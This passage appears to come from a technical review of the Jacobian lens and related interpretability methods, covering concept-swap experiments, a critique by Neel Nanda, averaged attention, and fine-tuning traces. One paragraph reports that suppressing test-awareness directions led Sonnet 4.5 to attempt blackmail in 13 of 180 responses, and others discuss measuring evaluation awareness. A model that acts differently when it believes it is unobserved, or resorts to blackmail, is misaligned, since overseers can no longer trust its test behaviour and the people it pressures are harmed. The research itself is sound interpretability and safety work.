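The simplest null control is to change the prompt. In one pair of prompts, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the word *is*, which both prompts share, the lens listed *safely*, *safe* and *maximum* for the normal dose, and *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *WARNING* for the overdose. In the base model, the same network before it was trained as an assistant, the lens listed *pain*, *now* and *feels* for both doses.

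Changing only the question that precedes a passage can also change the readings within it. One passage led up to an adjective. When the question was what the next word would be, the model gave an adjective, but neither *adjective* nor *adj* appeared among the top readings. When the question was which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions. Both versions had the same tokens at the positions being read, so differences in the local words can't explain the result.

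Other readings that depend on the prompt may do little more than repeat its content. Gurnee and colleagues told models to concentrate on something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. In a substantial fraction of trials, the lens ranked a matching word first at some point, which almost never happened without the instruction. But an appendix shows that mentioning the concept in the prompt worked nearly as well as an instruction to focus on it. These readings carry the prompt's content, but they are weak evidence that the model is following the instruction.

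The results of an experiment on choices are harder to explain as an echo of the prompt. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, then a statement that the latest outcome made the model happy or sad, and finally an instruction to consider repeating or switching. Both strategies appear in the prompt, but the lens mainly listed words for the one that fitted the outcome, such as *repeat* after a happy one. Swapping these contents between the happy and sad versions reversed the model's choice in both.

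### Swapping an unspoken step

Each vocabulary token has its own J-lens vector, the token's row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. An activation with 3 units of *spider* and 0.5 of *ant* becomes one with 0.5 of *spider* and 3 of *ant*, and the component orthogonal to both vectors does not change.

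For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, with random substitutes from the same category, the answer that fitted the substitute ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A random disturbance could easily cause a wrong answer, but it would rarely cause the specific one that fits the substitute.

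A swap can also change words that come before the one it targets. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens listed *fight* before the second line began. Swapping *fight* for *light* changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the model had chosen the earlier word to suit a rhyme it hadn't yet written.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept, *spider*, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping the answer, *8*, directly. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the *spider* vector worked only because it partly overlaps with the vector for *8*, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

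The arithmetic results are similar. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in Opus 4.5, 21 ranked first in the lens readout around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. To check this order without the lens, the researchers averaged activations over prompts in which an intermediate result had a different value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This replacement changed the answer around layer 71 for 21, around layer 79 for 42, and only in the last few layers for 49.

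In Sonnet 4.5, they also swapped 63 into different steps of this calculation. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A vector that just made the model say a particular number couldn't have both effects. However, swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen somewhere the lens doesn't reach.

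Gurnee and colleagues then built concept vectors from differences of means and split each one into two parts. The first was the closest match they could make by combining a few J-lens vectors (16 or 25, depending on the experiment), and the second was the remainder. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that such small combinations can express. The table gives success rates for two tasks. In one, the model thinks of an item and names it, and in the other, it recalls a fact through an unspoken step.

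| What they swapped | Naming: substitute in top five | Recall: matching answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounts for only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the recall task, yet it produces most of the vector's effect. The last row suggests that much of the remainder's effect arises because later layers use it to write the concept back into the J-space. These results are good evidence that the lens picks out directions the model uses, but they also mean that the lens misses most of what an activation contains about a concept.

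The swaps work much better for some subjects than others. When the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another in simple factual prompts, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them.

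### Random directions, random weights and shuffled words

Every swap in the naming task was the same size, so swap size can't explain the gap between 59% and 5%. Gurnee and colleagues used another equal-sized control with sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip involving croissants and the Louvre. For that sentence, they asked the model to name a country other than the one described. Across 63 such items, removing the direction for the implied concept (*France* in this example) between layers 38 and 54 made the model name that concept about five times as often. An equal-sized push against a different concept of the same category had a smaller effect.

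They also disabled the 1% of attention heads that relay J-lens directions most faithfully between positions. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained, compared with 86% when they disabled randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The readings therefore depend on these particular heads more than ordinary next-token prediction does.

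The J-lens also covers only a small part of an activation, as a comparison with random directions shows. In the middle layers, only about 25 J-lens vectors at a time help reconstruct the activation more than random directions do, and together they explain at most 10% more of its variance than the same number of random directions. In roughly the first third of the network, almost no J-lens vectors help more than random directions, and the readings are mostly noise.

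The J-lens is fairly robust to changes in how it is computed. Gurnee and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used medians instead of means and when they held attention patterns fixed during backpropagation. Their default for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the last, because the last layer sometimes adds noisy tokens. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other two lenses, and using 1,000 improved it only modestly.

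Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether J-lens vectors have the effects that their labels imply. They used 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 words, they added the word's J-lens vector, scaled to the typical length of an activation, about halfway through each network while the model read unrelated text. In 18 of the models, 92 to 100% of the words ranked first among 1,500 candidates when their vectors were added. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where the figure was 52% at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer.

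The side effects are more informative. Pushing a model towards *dog* should also raise *puppy* more than *carburetor*. If $v_s$ is the vector of the word that the researchers push towards, and $v_t$ that of another word, the lens predicts that the other word's score will change by about

$$\Delta z_{st} \approx \frac{\alpha r_\ell}{\sigma}\; v_t^\top \frac{v_s}{\lVert v_s\rVert}$$

where $\alpha r_\ell$ is the length of the push and $\sigma$ the typical scale of the final normalisation. Before comparing this with what happened, Murphy and Brostow subtracted the average effect of each push and the average change in each affected word. A word that rises whatever the push therefore earns the lens no credit. The mean rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.70. When they shuffled the words, it was between 0.01 and 0.04.

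J-lens vectors clearly differ in their effects, and their labels aren't arbitrary. But the vector for *dog* is the same for every prompt, and the experiment doesn't check whether the lens lists *dog* at the right moments. The experiment supports the lens's pairing of vectors with words, which is necessary for accurate readings but doesn't guarantee them.

Murphy and Brostow also ran a control with random weights. They measured how similarly models from different families arrange the same words' J-lens vectors, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1. Trained models scored 0.78 in late layers. When they randomised the layers of ten models but kept the trained unembeddings, the score was still 0.57. Much of the arrangement is therefore present without any trained layers, and training the layers adds about 0.21 to the score.

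### The invited review

Anthropic asked outside researchers to comment on the paper and published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Another commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he looked for simpler explanations of each result.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at *Paris* without using *France* as a step. Or the directions for *France* and *Paris* might overlap. In either case, swapping the country should work about as well as swapping the capital. In the middle layers of Anthropic's models, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the country) worked considerably better than swapping the answer, and Nanda thinks this makes both explanations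 unlikely. His replication on Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear-cut, since the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined.

He found no good alternative explanation for the poetry or choice experiments. He was also persuaded by the arithmetic, particularly because the difference-of-means vectors pointed to the same layers as the lens. However, Gurnee and colleagues show only a sample of layers, which may make the steps look more sharply separated than they are.

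Nanda was less convinced by two other results. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the lens listed *big* in English, and replacing *big* and *bigger* with *long* and *longer* changed the Chinese answer to "long". Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model partly works in English. Nanda points out that an English word and its translation may have similar directions, and that English tokens may rank higher just because their unembedding rows have larger norms.

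Nanda's other doubt concerns a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 originally remarked that it was being tested in 71% of responses. Removing the directions for words such as *fake* and *simulation* cut that share to 3% and raised attempted blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. The intervention may only have kept the model from writing those words, and a response that never mentions a test is likely to continue differently. Nanda still expects some real effect, because even the original responses that didn't mention a test contained no blackmail.

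Nanda nevertheless predicts "many false positives" in practice, either because the method errs or because people misread its output. He considers an average Jacobian a crude tool that will give noisy directions even for concepts it can capture, and he doubts that a model's concepts correspond neatly to single tokens. One reading in his replication is hard to judge. Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" often appeared on ambiguous sentences and became rarer when he and his collaborators added clarifying text. But they also appeared fairly often in ordinary chats, and he doesn't yet know whether those sentences were ambiguous too. He recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses and is more doubtful about using it to confirm them.

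### How often an ordinary reading is right

The swap experiments don't measure how often the lens is wrong when someone uses it on a new prompt without intervening. Gurnee and colleagues mostly used prompts with an unspoken step they knew in advance and counted how often the lens found it, which measures misses. Someone applying the lens to an unfamiliar prompt also needs to know how often it lists a word that corresponds to nothing in the model's processing. The researchers acknowledge that some readings make no sense to them, even in the middle layers, but they haven't measured how many.

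One of their experiments comes close to measuring false alarms. They asked models to silently count the characters in a line, then checked what share of the numbers at the top of the lens output matched the true count. For Opus 4.5, the share ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the instruction's wording. Some of the wrong numbers may be accurate readings of a miscount by the model.

It's easier to show that readings differ on average between conditions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports how often words related to falsity appeared in J-lens readings. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the system prompt contained a false statement than when it was empty. In a model trained to accept such statements, true and false ones gave similar readings. The comparison has a sensible baseline, but it averages over many tokens, so it doesn't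 show how far to trust any single reading.

Results for individual cases vary a lot. Gurnee and colleagues scored evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by comparing the lens's probabilities for *fictional* and *simulation* with those for 100 unrelated words. The score agreed fairly well with another interpretability method, which turns activations into written descriptions and can also be wrong. The AUC was 0.853, meaning that a random positive case scored above a random negative one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

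*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead used an observable outcome, whether a model would go on to emit a particular marker. Anthropic's version of the J-lens score had a median AUC of only 0.531 across four benchmarks. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, with individual benchmarks ranging from 0.516 to 0.821. Since the choice of words affects the score, the low median doesn't show that the activations lacked the information.

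Even a correct reading may have little to do with what the model is currently doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and set it several tasks on each. With a Spanish passage, the lens listed *Spanish* whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

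## The view that input-independent structure is a finding in its own right

A third view is that the part of a reading that stays the same across prompts can be a useful result. It may reflect what a network learned in training, what someone later fine-tuned it on, or what kind of answer an instruction calls for. Sceptics and defenders both want a reading to change with the prompt, and treat the constant part as something to subtract or rule out. On the third view, a researcher goes wrong only by describing a property of the model as specific to one prompt.

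### Constant attention matrices

For a text of $n$ tokens, the weights with which tokens draw on one another in attention head $h$ form an $n \times n$ matrix $A^h$. The head computes this matrix afresh for every input and multiplies it by $V^h$, which holds one vector per token. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how much trained models need the fresh computation. They ran each head on a corpus $D$ of unlabelled text, averaged its matrices entry by entry, and used the average for every input:

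$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A^h_i$$

The head's output is now $C^hV^h$ instead of $A^hV^h$. It still depends on the text through $V^h$, but the fifth token gives the second token the same weight whatever the two words are.

Hassid and colleagues applied this to two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole text at once rather than generating one word after another. They froze each model and trained probes on its activations for six tasks, first with the original matrices and then with the constant ones. Replacing every matrix lowered scores by 8% on average, but replacing only the half that depended least on the input rarely made much difference.

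These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa:

| Attention matrices | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average over the task's own texts | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Average over MNLI texts | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.87 | – | 0.89 | 0.93 |
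| Weights that fade with distance | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Identity (each token attends to itself) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| All zeros (no attention) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The averaged matrices contain useful information. On named entities, the model keeps most of its score with them, but drops to about 0.56 with identity or zero matrices. The hand-written matrix gets 0.77, so attending to nearby words explains only part of the benefit. Averages from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, work about as well on the other tasks as averages from each task's own texts, which suggests that the regularities come from the trained heads and not from a particular dataset.

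However, the 8% figure understates the importance of attention. On MRPC, a model with no attention scores 0.80 against 0.85, so the task barely tests attention. On CoLA, averaging lowers the score by a third. Averaging also hurts masked-word prediction, which these models learn in pretraining, more than it hurts the classification tasks. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because ELECTRA, which has a different training objective, loses less. But ELECTRA is much worse at predicting masked words to begin with, so its score may have had less room to fall.

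The models that scored best with their original attention also lost the most from averaging. This is only suggestive, since there were just six models and they differed in design as well as quality. Adler and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with their three Pythia models, which do generate text. They average differently, measuring how much one word attends to another regardless of position. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with averaged attention all three did about equally well. The larger models' advantage therefore seems to come from processing that depends on context.

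In another test on generative models, replacing attention heads with fixed averages did less harm midway through training than after it. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, picked the heads whose attention varied least between inputs and fixed that attention at its average. When they did this to a quarter of the heads of a 124-million-parameter model halfway through training, perplexity rose by only about 0.8%. The same replacement after training raised it by 8.2%. They also fixed 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B without training it further, and its average score across five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points. The score fell more when they fixed a larger share.

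Small drops in performance halfway through training are weaker evidence for the averages than they seem, because the rest of the network can adapt. At 25% replacement, fixed patterns that Li and colleagues built from random numbers did only slightly worse than the averages. The RoBERTa table is better evidence because the network could not adjust in that test.

Fixed attention also limits what a model can learn to do. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that models trained with random, fixed attention throughout did worse than ordinary transformers at language modelling, and fell further behind on retrieval tasks as the tasks became more complex. Models that computed attention from the input, but with random weights that never changed, came surprisingly close to ordinary ones. So having attention that responds to the input seems to matter more than learning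 how to compute it.

Adler and colleagues also show that models learn their average attention. With word frequency taken out, a head's attention to different words varies by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, as expected from random weights, and by a factor of more than 20 at the end. Using only these averages and the model's weights, they predicted how the average activation for each of 1,000 common words changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between the predicted and true averages was 0.91, compared with 0.80 when they ran each word through the model alone and 0.67 when they gave each word another word's attention pattern.

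The average is also a useful baseline. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their output on ordinary text departed from the average, and heads that earlier research had linked to learning from the prompt were near the top. Heads that track position also ranked high, so a large departure doesn't show what a head does.

### Fine-tuning subjects in random text

Researchers often fine-tune a model on one narrow subject to create a test case for interpretability methods, such as a model that believes a set of false facts about baking cakes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that they could often identify the subject without seeing the training data or asking about it. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of web text, unrelated to the subject. For each of the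 first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Their Activation Difference Lens reads this average with existing tools, including the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating tokens, then records which tokens the model is likely to produce. They also use the vector to steer the fine-tuned model while it answers ordinary requests.

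One model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope listed *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty*, along with some formatting tokens. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

Random text can reveal the subject because the trace doesn't depend on the text. Suppose fine-tuning adds a fixed vector $b$ to every activation, plus a change $r_{i,j}$ that varies with the input. Then

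$$\bar\delta_j = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{i,j}$$

and over thousands of unrelated texts, the varying changes largely cancel. Subtracting the original model's activations also removes the generic structure that the two models share, which would otherwise dominate the first tokens. Later positions also contained traces of the subject, but generally weaker ones.

Minder and colleagues think the fixed vector is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always favouring cake-related text, without learning when the subject is relevant. They tested this in three models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. Error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three. On ordinary web text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting. It rose slightly for Gemma, but no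 more than in the control.

The control directions were differences between pairs of activations on chat text. Random directions would have been too easy a comparison, because a model may hardly use them. The control directions had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

To see how useful the traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the training objectives of 33 fine-tuned models. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. An answer usually had to identify only the general subject to get a 2, but needed details to get a higher grade.

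| Agent | Questions it could ask | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens reveals the subject very well but is much less reliable on details. The agent without the lens did well on models that had learned a word-guessing game, because the game is openly mentioned in those models' responses.

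The result also depends heavily on how narrow the training was. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. Adding just one web text for every ten fine-tuning samples greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades never exceeded 2. But the models also absorbed the intended false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases, and an interpretability method that finds a hidden objective in one may be detecting little more than this constant bias.

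A reading of $\bar\delta_j$ would fail a prompt swap by design. If a lens applied to a cake-trained model produced words about baking while the model processed a page about tax law, the model might indeed represent baking there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the page had prompted it. Studying that page more closely would not reveal the mistake, which would only show up in a comparison with the original model.

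### What an instruction changes for every input

A prompt often combines an instruction with some material, such as a story to classify. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) asked how much of an instruction's effect stays the same whatever the material. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two instructions, A and B, and recorded the activation at the last token of the input. They looked for a single map that would turn the activations under A into those under B, fitting each map on four-fifths of the texts or images and testing it on the rest.

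Each map in the series can do everything the previous one can. The simplest is a shift, which adds the difference between the two average activations to every activation. The next can also rotate or reflect the whole set of activations and rescale it. In the table, $x$ is an activation under A, $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $D$ scales each axis separately, $M$ is any matrix and $g$ is a small neural network. The answers come from a test in which LLaVA-OneVision received an image and the question "What is the capital of France?" Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried to make it count the people in the image instead by replacing one activation, at layer 22 of 28. Without the replacement, the model answered "Paris" every time.

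| Replacement activation | Formula | Answers for seven images |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | $x+b$ | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | $b+c(x-a)Q$ | 2, 0, 2, 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| Rotation and separate scaling | $b+(x-a)QD$ | 2, 0, 2, 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| Affine map | $b+(x-a)M$ | 2, 0, 0, 5, 4, 2, 3 |
| Nonlinear map | $b+g(x-a)$ | 2, 0, 0, 5, 4, 2, 1 |
| Actual activation under the counting question | | 2, 0, 0, 5, 4, 10, 1 |

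The shift changes the kind of answer from a city to a number, but the number does not depend on the image. Adding a rotation makes five of the seven answers match those from the actual counting activation. The affine map also matches five, and the nonlinear map matches six. Like the shift, the rotation $Q$ is the same for every image, but its output still depends on the activation it rotates. Some of the image-specific information may also come from later layers, which can attend to the image.

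When the original question was "Are there people in this image?", adding the shift alone made LLaVA-OneVision give the reference count for four of five images with people, although it still answered "no" for two images without any. The activations presumably already contained much of the information needed for counting. Qwen3-VL mostly kept giving answers such as "yes, there are people" after the same kind of shift, and it usually gave a count only with one of the more flexible maps.

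Across models and datasets, the shift explained the largest share of the change in activations, especially in early layers, and the affine map added the next largest share. To measure behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte scored whether each answer addressed the new question and whether it was correct. The shift alone had a substantial effect, but the maps beyond it brought the biggest improvement, and answers kept getting closer to those from the actual activation as the maps became more flexible.

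Explained variance alone would understate the importance of the more complex maps. When the question asks for a count, activations for images with similar numbers of people move closer together. Neither a shift nor a rotation with uniform scaling can produce this arrangement, because both leave the relative distances between activations unchanged. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing it.

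The maps also depend partly on the inputs used to fit them. In Llama 3 8B, maps that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted with reworded questions worked nearly as well as the original ones, except in the earliest layers. But when they fitted maps on emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less in the deeper layers, so part of what looked constant was specific to the stories.

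### Constant across prompts but specific to something else

"Generic" is often used to mean both that a quantity is independent of the input and that it carries no information at all, but these cases show that a quantity can be independent of the input and still carry information about something else. The average attention matrices depend on what the heads learned, the activation differences depend on the fine-tuning data, and the shift between two instructions depends on the instructions. A researcher who varied only the images would call that shift generic, although it reflects the instruction half of the prompt.

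Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, show how the same data can give either kind of constancy. They measured how much each head attended to each token of a document, weighted by the size of what the head passed on from that token. For one document, this gives a table with a row for every head and a column for every token. They summarised the table in two ways for 67 language models.

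Adding up each row gives each head's share of the total attention. This profile of shares hardly depends on the document. Profiles from two halves of a model's documents had a correlation of 0.99, while profiles from models with different architectures had a correlation of only 0.37. The profile is therefore useless for interpreting a particular document, but it can help manage memory. When a long text fills a model's memory, each head needs a limit on how much it keeps. Maiorca and colleagues set these limits once per model, using a version of the profile computed on ordinary text, and the results were competitive with methods that recalculate the limits for each document.

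Adding up each column gives the attention each token receives from the whole model, and here the pattern is reversed. A model's profile for a document correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different one. This profile would easily pass a prompt-swap test, but it contains little that is specific to the model that produced it.

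## What an averaged operator keeps and what it discards

An averaged operator is a fixed matrix that replaces something that varies with the input, such as an attention pattern or a Jacobian. The J-lens multiplies such a matrix by the activation it reads. Since the matrix is fixed, any difference between two prompts' readings must come from their activations. Words that appear in both readings are harder to trace, because the average activation, the matrix and the model's last step can all produce them regardless of the prompt.

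### The constant part of a score

Let $\mu$ be the mean activation at a layer over many texts, and let $\delta = h - \mu$ be how far one activation departs from it. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, note that the final normalisation divides every token's score by the same positive number $r$, so a token's rank depends on a single inner product. With a bias term added, the J-lens score of token $w$ is

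$$\text{score}_w = \frac{d_w^\top \mu + d_w^\top \delta}{r} + b_w, \qquad d_w = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma\, u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding, and $\Gamma$ is the fixed factor by which the normalisation rescales each coordinate. The bias $b_w$ exists in GPT-2 but not in many newer models. Only $\delta$ and $r$ depend on the prompt, and $r$ is the same for every token.

Suppose activations have two numbers and their mean is (4, 1). A prompt about whales gives (4, 3) and a prompt about tax gives (4, −1), so the deviations are (0, 2) and (0, −2). The matrix $J$ doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "and", (0, 2) for "whale" and (0, −2) for "tax". Without normalisation or bias, the scores are:

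| Token | Mean part | Deviation, whale prompt | Score, whale prompt | Deviation, tax prompt | Score, tax prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| whale | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| tax | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 | 2 |

"And" ranks first for both prompts. Subtracting the mean part puts "whale" first for one prompt and "tax" first for the other. The matrix $J$ partly causes the original ranking, because it doubles a number that is the same for both prompts, which promotes a word unrelated to either. The logit lens, which skips $J$, would have ranked "whale" above "and" on the whale prompt, by 6 to 4.

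The result also depends on which texts go into the mean. If they were all about whales, the mean would be (4, 3), the whale prompt would have no deviation, and subtracting the mean would delete the right answer.

Some researchers now routinely subtract a baseline. Most measurements in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) subtract the mean activation over 20,000 sentences before comparing the activation with a direction. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, counts how often the J-lens ranks a relevant name in its top 100 and subtracts the same count for a control name. Subtracting the control count cancels the constant part only on average, because each name has its own $d_w^\top\mu$.

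A more direct test changes only the activation, so the constant part can't explain any change in the result. Gong and colleagues, who extended the J-lens from single tokens to phrases such as "black hole", kept the candidate phrases and their directions fixed and swapped in an activation from a paired prompt. The ranking shifted sharply towards the phrase that fitted the new prompt. In another comparison, *humour or irony* ranked 3rd for a remark in a sarcastic context and 4,930th for the same remark in a sincere one.

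An averaged Jacobian can also produce a word list without an activation. *DV-Lens* (2026) applies one to the columns of a model's weight matrices to get each column's average effect on the vocabulary. The paper calls this "a parameter footprint" and distinguishes it from the column's contribution on any particular prompt.

### What survives the averaging

An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them. Suppose the Jacobian stretches one direction ninefold and leaves another unchanged in half of all contexts, and does the reverse in the other half. The average stretches both directions fivefold, even though every individual Jacobian stretches one direction nine times as much as the other.

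Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, looked for this effect in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They computed 768 Jacobians per model from 96 passages, including code, poems, recipes and encyclopedia articles in six languages. The mean Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones in how strongly it stretches its top 100 directions.

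They also worked out which directions an average favours. Let $K_{c,\tau}\,v$ be the effect of a small push along direction $v$, in context $c$, on the final activation $\tau$ tokens later. If $v$ has length 1, the size of the averaged effect is

$$\lVert Jv \rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{a}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}$$

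The first factor is the typical size of the effect. The other two range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). The denominators cancel when you multiply the three factors, so the formula holds for any collection of matrices, not just those from language models.

The example below applies the averaged operator to three directions, with two contexts and two later positions. For simplicity, a push can only move the final activation up or down along one line.

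| Effect of the push | Context A | Context B | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Averaged effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small but steady | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Varies by position | +3, −1 | +3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses between contexts | +3, +3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The direction that reverses has three times the effect of the steady one in each context, but its effects cancel out in the average. A direction's effect might reverse like this after the model reads "today is opposite day", one of Ostrow and colleagues' examples. So when the J-lens doesn't list a concept, the model may still be using it in a way that depends on the context.

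None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues use an example with two directions to prove that a direction can survive averaging yet explain almost none of the variance. The first direction has the same effect everywhere, while the effect of the second reverses between contexts and from one token to the next, so only the first survives. If activations have 100 times more variance along the second direction, the first explains about 1% of the total. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% and leaves the averaged matrix unchanged.

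This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space accounts for only a small part of an activation's variance. But the theorem doesn't predict that the part will be small, because it allows a share of any size.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on an artificial language whose tokens gave intermittent information about three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. The researchers could change how long a variable's state persisted, which sets the size of its effect, and how fast the variable moved around the ring, which sets the effect's consistency across positions. In a third experiment, an extra symbol sometimes reversed what a token indicated about a variable, which made the variable's effect less consistent across contexts.

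The lens's strongest directions matched the hidden variables in the predicted order. This held in every training run with persistence, and with speed it held in every run at one layer and all but one at the other. The context experiment also produced the predicted order, but the results were noisier, and some of the lens's directions tracked other things, such as whether the current token revealed the variables. When the chance of a reversal was 50%, the consistency across contexts should have been 0 in theory, but it was much higher in the transformers.

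Ostrow and colleagues also predicted how persistent a stationary variable must be to rank above a moving one in the lens. The prediction was exact for a mathematically ideal predictor and off by up to 0.07 for the transformers, on a scale where 1 means the state never resets. They tested these predictions only on toy models, where they knew every hidden variable in advance. Nobody has shown that the same three factors explain which concepts the J-lens finds in a large model.

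A plain average over later positions favours information that changes slowly, such as a document's topic, over information that changes with every word, such as grammar. Based on the theory, Ostrow and colleagues built other lenses that weight the later positions with a wave of a chosen frequency. In the toy task, these lenses picked out the variables that changed at the matching speed.

### Is the average a regression line?

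A rival account treats the averaged Jacobian as a kind of regression. Suppose a researcher collects many activations $h$, together with the final activations $y$ that follow them (averaged over later positions), and fits the best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$. The least-squares solution is

$$y \approx \mathbb{E}[y] + W^*(h - \mu), \qquad W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

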